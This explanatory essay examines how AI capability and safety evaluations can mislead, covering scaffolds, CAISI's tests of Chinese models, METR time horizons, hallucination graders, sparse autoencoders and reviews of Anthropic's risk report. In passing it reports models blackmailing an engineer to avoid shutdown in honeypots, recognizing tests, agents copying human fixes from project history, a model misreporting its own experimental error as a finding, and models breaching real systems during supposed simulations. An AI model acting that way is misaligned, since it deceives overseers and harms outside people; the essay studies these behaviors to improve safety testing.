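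Open models are also difficult to evaluate because many companies host the same model. When Epoch sent GPQA Diamond to several hosts, some returned error messages or answers that broke off early. gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and several hosts allow fewer. One host never received the setting that controls how long gpt-oss reasons, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Epoch counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment to show their effect, but it normally fixes them before publishing a score. The faults were more common with newer models, which independent evaluators most want to test quickly.

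*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how using the same scaffold for every model can change a comparison. CAIS tested every model on the 731 public tasks with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check its set-up. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Developer's score | Codex | Terminus-2 |
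|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | – | 51.4 |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' scores but trails it by 6.2 points with the Terminus-2 harness. The harness also changes the gaps between OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 is 12.2 points ahead of its mini version in Terminus-2 but only 4.0 points ahead in Codex.

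A single scaffold may suit some models better than others. OpenAI's models do much worse without Codex's tools, while the Claude models did about as well as Anthropic had reported, or better. Results with Terminus-2 therefore show how well models work with a bare command line, but are weaker evidence of what each can do with its developer's intended tools. Epoch recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product, such as Claude Code, for measuring how much a model can do.

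Most of GPT-5.4's shortfall disappears in Codex, and chance could account for the remaining 3.0 points. CAIS also hid the project's history and blocked GitHub, because agents in ordinary command-line scaffolds can look up the human fix in the history or download the corrected code from GitHub. It published examples of agents doing both, but did not report how many points this added. An outside score can therefore be lower because the evaluator brought out less of the model's ability or because it prevented cheating.

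### The US government's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has compared several Chinese models with American ones. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included two with non-public questions. One is PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating programs between programming languages. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

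DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table compares the percentage scores of V4 and Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94 | 96 | +2 |
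| FrontierScience | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| PortBench (non-public) | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 63 | 46 | −17 |

V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 on most of the public tests but is far behind on both restricted ones. Leaked questions, or training aimed at well-known benchmarks, would produce this pattern. But the restricted tests also measure different skills, since translating a whole program differs from fixing a bug. The mathematics tests also leave little room for a stronger model to pull ahead. Testing for leaks would require new questions that closely match the old ones, like the arithmetic problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned for GSM1k.

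V4 may also have performed worse under CAISI's setup than under DeepSeek's. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced its score on GPQA Diamond. That rules out a broken installation, but GPQA Diamond requires no tools, so it is a weak check on the setup for the agent tests. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. A poor scaffold would not explain the 17-point gap on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI does not list among its agent tests.

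To turn these scores into a lag in months, CAISI estimated a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It calculated the chance that a model solves a task from θ − δ, using Arena's formula for two competing models with the task in place of the opponent. CAISI reports θ on a scale where 200 more points triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so on a task that Opus 4.6 solves 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), V4 should succeed about a third of the time (odds of 0.5).

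The estimate weights five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. For the nine benchmarks in the table, this rule puts half the weight on the three where V4 did worst, because ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test are each the only benchmark in their field. Giving mathematics and science more weight would shorten the eight-month lag.

DeepSeek also claimed less for V4 than its benchmark table suggested. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the best models. CAISI's estimate of the gap is therefore two to five months longer than DeepSeek's own. CAISI is an American agency and so not a neutral judge of Chinese products, but it also reported that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

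CAISI's other evaluations found similar weaknesses in agent tasks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that in an earlier CAISI comparison of DeepSeek and US models on 19 benchmarks, the largest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking also trailed leading US models on such tasks. Chinese models may be weaker agents, or CAISI's scaffold may suit them less well. Repeating the test with the same scaffold cannot distinguish between these explanations.

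Some gaps are too large to be likely results of chance or a slightly unsuitable scaffold. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved full control of its target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its average understates what it can sometimes do. The agencies called the assessment preliminary because how the model was hosted limited which tests they could run.

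### Models on Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested models on work its employees do regularly, such as planning research, analyzing data and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the first round.

That score means the work met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading lists, not that the models could do 65% of the job. The unmet items may be the hardest ones, and a manager would have sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

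*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

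Models that tie on the index can still differ widely in individual fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the index by field for the previous versions of these models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

Models can rank differently on other sets of new tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they too found it weak at software engineering. Epoch's result is good evidence that the index misses something important about these two models, but it covers only a few kinds of work at one research organization, so it does not establish which model is better at work in general.

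The averages also leave out a basic chart-making task, which Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining scores understate progress.

The Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance projects, shows progress more directly. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to CAIS's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had better scaffolds (the software around a model), which may account for some of the sixfold rise.

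### The length of tasks that models can complete

METR measures progress by how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, after timing experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

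P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Task length is measured in a person's working time, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

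METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The horizon grows about threefold a year at the first rate and tenfold at the second. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

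As horizons grow, they become harder to measure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so few were hard enough to show its limit. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this was much too low. The latest figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

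Adding harder tasks is expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had measured how long people took for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest.

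Errors in these human times affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested a range of such errors. Horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The reanalysis could not check whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR had, its time estimates for those tasks would be too low, and the real growth would be faster than it reports.

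A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The small difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks may have sped up earlier growth, but it cannot explain growth since the best models passed 30 minutes.

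The more important uncertainty is how far the trend applies to work that a program cannot check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily reward correct answers during training. METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on these too, but from a lower level. One task was to design new evaluations for AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Such tasks need human graders, who add to the cost and can disagree in ways that unit tests do not.

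Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal data from OpenAI and Google, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which predicts a model's horizon from its score on Epoch's index instead of measuring it. The ratios are evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to take over 27 hours of an employee's ordinary work, but they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

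## Re-evaluating safety benchmarks and safety methods

A capability score rises when a model does something it could not do before, but a safety score often rises when a model stops doing something, such as inventing facts, deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. This makes faults in safety tests harder to notice. A safety test that misses a bad behavior produces a good score, which gives the developer little reason to look for a fault, whereas a capability test that misses a skill produces a low score that the developer has reason to investigate.

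Even if a model never misbehaves in a sound test, the result only puts an upper bound on how often it might. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no misbehavior in 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses.

The trials also have to bring the behavior out. As a rough description,

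measured rate = r × d

where r is how often the model misbehaves in real use and d is how strongly the test provokes the behavior and records it. If the measured rate drops from 20% to 1%, the model may have improved, which lowers r. It may instead have learned to recognize the test, which lowers d.

A search for past misbehavior has the same weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a group of transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them only while assembling transcripts for METR. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for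 signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It is much better evidence that there were no more, though it relies on the filter and on a Claude model's judgment of other Claude models.

### Training close to the test

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior away. It measured success with three honeypots, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

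The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, using about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resists the temptation. A Claude model wrote the transcripts. This training had surprisingly little effect, but it worked much better when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values. To get such transcripts, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and removed it before training.

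Their best dataset looked quite different from the test. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should act and why.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
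| Scenarios like the test, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

On the honeypots alone, the large dataset of similar scenarios and the small dataset of advice look equally good. Kutasov and colleagues then used an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehavior on the held-out audit measures, so it had mostly lowered d. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of the audit.

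Released models followed the same pattern. Of these, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

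Small details of a scenario can also change the result. In a sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction. A test that used only the name Claude would have made the model look safer than it was.

Kutasov and colleagues also reused the honeypots adaptively for the advice dataset, comparing many variants of their data on the same three scenarios. A fall from 22% to 1% is too large for selection to explain, and the audit supports the result. The smaller differences between variants are less certain. Leaving out one step that improved the prompts gave a rate of 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

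### Capability counted as safety

A safety score can also rise only because the model has become more capable. A model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements, and a model that follows complicated instructions better will break fewer rules by accident. If the developer then attributes the higher score to safety research, that explanation is wrong even though the score is accurate.

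*Safetywashing* (2024) looked for benchmarks that allow the practice it is named after, presenting capability gains as safety progress. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute, so a developer could have raised them by training a larger model.

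An invented example shows how to use such a correlation. Five models take a general capability test and two safety tests.

| Model | Capability | Safety test 1 | Safety test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 47 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 52 | 72 |
| D | 70 | 66 | 58 |
| E | 80 | 71 | 63 |

Safety test 1 ranks the models exactly as the capability test does, so the rank correlation is 1. For safety test 2 it is 0.3. Now suppose a new model scores 90 on capability and 81 on safety test 1. That is ten points better than any earlier model, but a straight line through the first five predicts 81.5 for a model of that capability. The part of the gain that could be due to safety work is

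safety score − score expected at that capability

which here is slightly below zero.

*Safetywashing* proposes defining AI safety research as a set of goals that can be empirically separated from general progress in capabilities. This would discourage developers from presenting the effects of scale as safety progress, but a benchmark that closely tracks capability may still measure something users need. For example, a model that makes fewer false statements because it knows more is safer for someone who asks it about medicines. The definition is mainly useful for deciding where extra safety research is necessary, since problems that shrink as models grow may need less of it.

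Capability and safety may also be highly correlated because companies with the most computing power can usually afford the most safety training, even if neither causes the other. Researchers can separate the effects of capability and safety training by adding a safety method to one model and leaving everything else the same, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Their advice dataset reduced misbehavior on the honeypots, and greater capability is an unlikely explanation because the model's size and original training had not changed.

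A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark measures safety. Random errors in a benchmark weaken its correlation with other measures. If half of the variation in its scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.64 (0.9 × √0.5). A badly built safety test could therefore look independent of capability. The published correlations also describe models from 2024 or earlier, and they may differ for models that act as agents and can do much more harm.

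### How graders affect hallucination detectors

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fact, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be false. To evaluate detectors, researchers need to know which answers are false, but a person cannot check every one. Many studies have therefore used ROUGE to judge this, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

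Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a short answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is "John Adams" and a model replies "John Quincy Adams", who was a different president. The reply contains both words of the reference, so recall is 1, and two of its three words match, so precision is 2/3. This gives a ROUGE score of 0.8, which is above the usual threshold of 0.3, so the grader marks the reply as correct.

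*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a language model judge against human labels for 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to general knowledge questions. ROUGE was usually right when it labeled an answer a hallucination, but it missed many other hallucinations. The judge detected far more of them and agreed more closely with the human labels. Replacing ROUGE with the judge also lowered the scores of established hallucination detectors.

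If some labels are wrong at random, even a perfect detector disagrees with them, so correcting them should raise its score. The fall in scores therefore suggests that the detectors and ROUGE made some of the same mistakes, and that the detectors were marked correct when they matched ROUGE's errors. The detectors and ROUGE might both, for instance, react to the length or wording of an answer instead of its truth.

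The 200 answers do not show how often ROUGE is wrong in general, because the sample deliberately included many cases in which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Exactly one of them was right in each of these cases, which makes the sample an efficient way to find out which grader to trust when they disagree. But if the two disagreed on only 5% of ordinary answers, switching graders would change only 5% of the labels. A model judge may also share weaknesses with detectors built on language models.

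Faulty labels can also understate performance. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined whether they make language models look worse at spotting hallucinations than they are. It collected up to 100 cases in which the dataset's label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree, and had two people judge them again.

This procedure tends to favor the models. If both models disagree with a label, the review can only raise their scores, because the original label counted them as wrong. Nobody reviews cases where both models agree with a wrong label. The reviewers also saw the models' explanations and had no special knowledge of the subjects, so a fluent explanation could have persuaded them. Having people review a random sample of all cases without seeing the models' answers would avoid both problems.

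### Simple baselines and shallow tests

Weak baselines are as much a problem for safety methods as for the methods in earlier sections. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for looking inside a language model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild x from a small number of features, which researchers hope will correspond to concepts that people can understand:

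z = ReLU(W·x + b)

rebuilt x = D·z + c

The encoder W determines how strongly each feature is present, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder D holds one direction for each feature. Training adjusts W and D so that the rebuilt x is close to the original while most entries of z are zero. If a feature reliably showed that a model was being deceptive, developers could monitor it. Anyone relying on such features first needs evidence that training found real concepts.

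*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which one part stays at or near its random starting values. One version freezes the decoder, another freezes the encoder, and a third, called "soft-frozen", lets the decoder move only slightly. The researchers replaced a language model's activations with each autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The two frozen versions did slightly worse than the fully trained autoencoders. The soft-frozen version came close to a standard trained autoencoder and sometimes did better.

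They also used sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognize a concept in a text. When a probe could use the best five features, the frozen versions trailed the trained ones by only 3% to 8%. The gap is probably small partly because of selection. An autoencoder has so many features that when a researcher picks the five that best match a concept, some will match fairly well by chance.

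A good score on such a test is weak evidence that the features are concepts the language model uses, because the frozen versions, whose features are nearly random, score almost as well. A paper that reports only the trained autoencoder's score leaves out this comparison, which readers need to interpret the score. These results do not show that sparse autoencoders are useless, since the trained ones kept a small lead and the frozen versions are not entirely random, as training still adjusts the rest of the system.

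*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites research showing that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. A supposed deception feature that appears with one seed but not another may be an accident of training. Researchers can check this easily by training several autoencoders and looking for features that appear in all of them.

Machine unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private data or dangerous technical information, is also hard to evaluate. The simplest test is to question the model on the subject before and after, but this can't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped giving the answers. A better test is to train the treated model on the subject again and compare it with a model trained from the start without the material. If the treated model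 learns the subject much faster, some of the knowledge was still there.

Unlearning methods should also be compared with a simple baseline, an instruction telling the model not to discuss a subject. Such an instruction lowers the model's score on questions about the subject without removing any knowledge, so an unlearning method has to do better than the instruction on a test that can detect hidden knowledge. Defenses against misuse have the same problem, and their reported robustness has often fallen when other researchers tested them harder.

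### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also combine many safety tests into a general judgment about whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the August 2026 edition raised the risk rating for models that might tamper with an organization's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to the recent cybersecurity incidents.

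Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case on misalignment from a series of claims. The main ones are, in simplified form:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could not do much harm without being noticed.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is likely to do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model in all situations and has escaped notice is very unlikely.
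- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

Support for the third claim comes partly from experience with earlier models and partly from tests for misaligned behavior. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after seeing Anthropic's comments.

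METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

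The most serious criticism is that safety tests may not detect unsafe models, because passing a test provides little evidence of safety if unsafe models usually pass it too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The model then passes a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe models pass 80% of the time. This multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the probability only to 91.4%. If unsafe models passed just 20% of the time, the same result would raise it to 97.7%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how often unsafe models pass, and developers have few known examples of dangerous models on which to measure this.

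METR had raised the same concern before. In its March review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model might have known it was being tested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claim that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing response as a "no". METR agreed because of its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field.

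In these cases a correct conclusion rested on weak evidence, so its correctness is little evidence that the method will give the right answer next time. An argument from limited capability also stops holding as models improve, and the time horizons that METR measures are growing quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

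METR had much more information for the November review, including a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work before that and did not have this access, so their doubts about monitoring are based on what Anthropic chose to write down. A reviewer inside the company could check the monitoring directly and might find it better or worse than the written account suggests.

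### Safety gains that survived re-testing

The clearest case of a safety gain that carried over again comes from experiments by Kutasov and colleagues. Besides the advice dataset, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Neither was about blackmail or resembled the honeypots. Training on a large, well-made collection of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That rate is still high, but the improvement is large for material so different from the test.

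Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether later training would undo the gain. They gave a small model four kinds of early training, then put all four versions through the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution started ahead and stayed ahead, both on the honeypots and on a lighter version of the audit. But the reinforcement learning covered only tasks meant to make the model harmless. A developer's full training also rewards success at programming and other work, which can teach a model to cut corners. They do not claim that their methods prevent this.

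Results from outside testers are harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a cybersecurity exercise 43 times, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate of such incidents under these conditions is about 11% to 35%.

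Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realized they were being evaluated. These explanations correspond to r and d in the earlier formula, and a lower rate of misbehavior fits both. Testers could limit the comparison to runs where neither model shows any sign of suspecting a test, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

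The evidence that safety gains are real is much weaker than the evidence for capability gains. Outside groups have re-run capability tests on many companies' models, and researchers can use new competition problems to confirm a gain within days, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the model can detect that it is being tested. The best evidence for a safety gain comes from one company, Anthropic, which trained the models, wrote the scenarios and built the audit. Most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models. Anthropic applied the methods to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but it changed many other things at the same time.

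Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but Kutasov and colleagues write that their audits cannot rule out situations where the model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.
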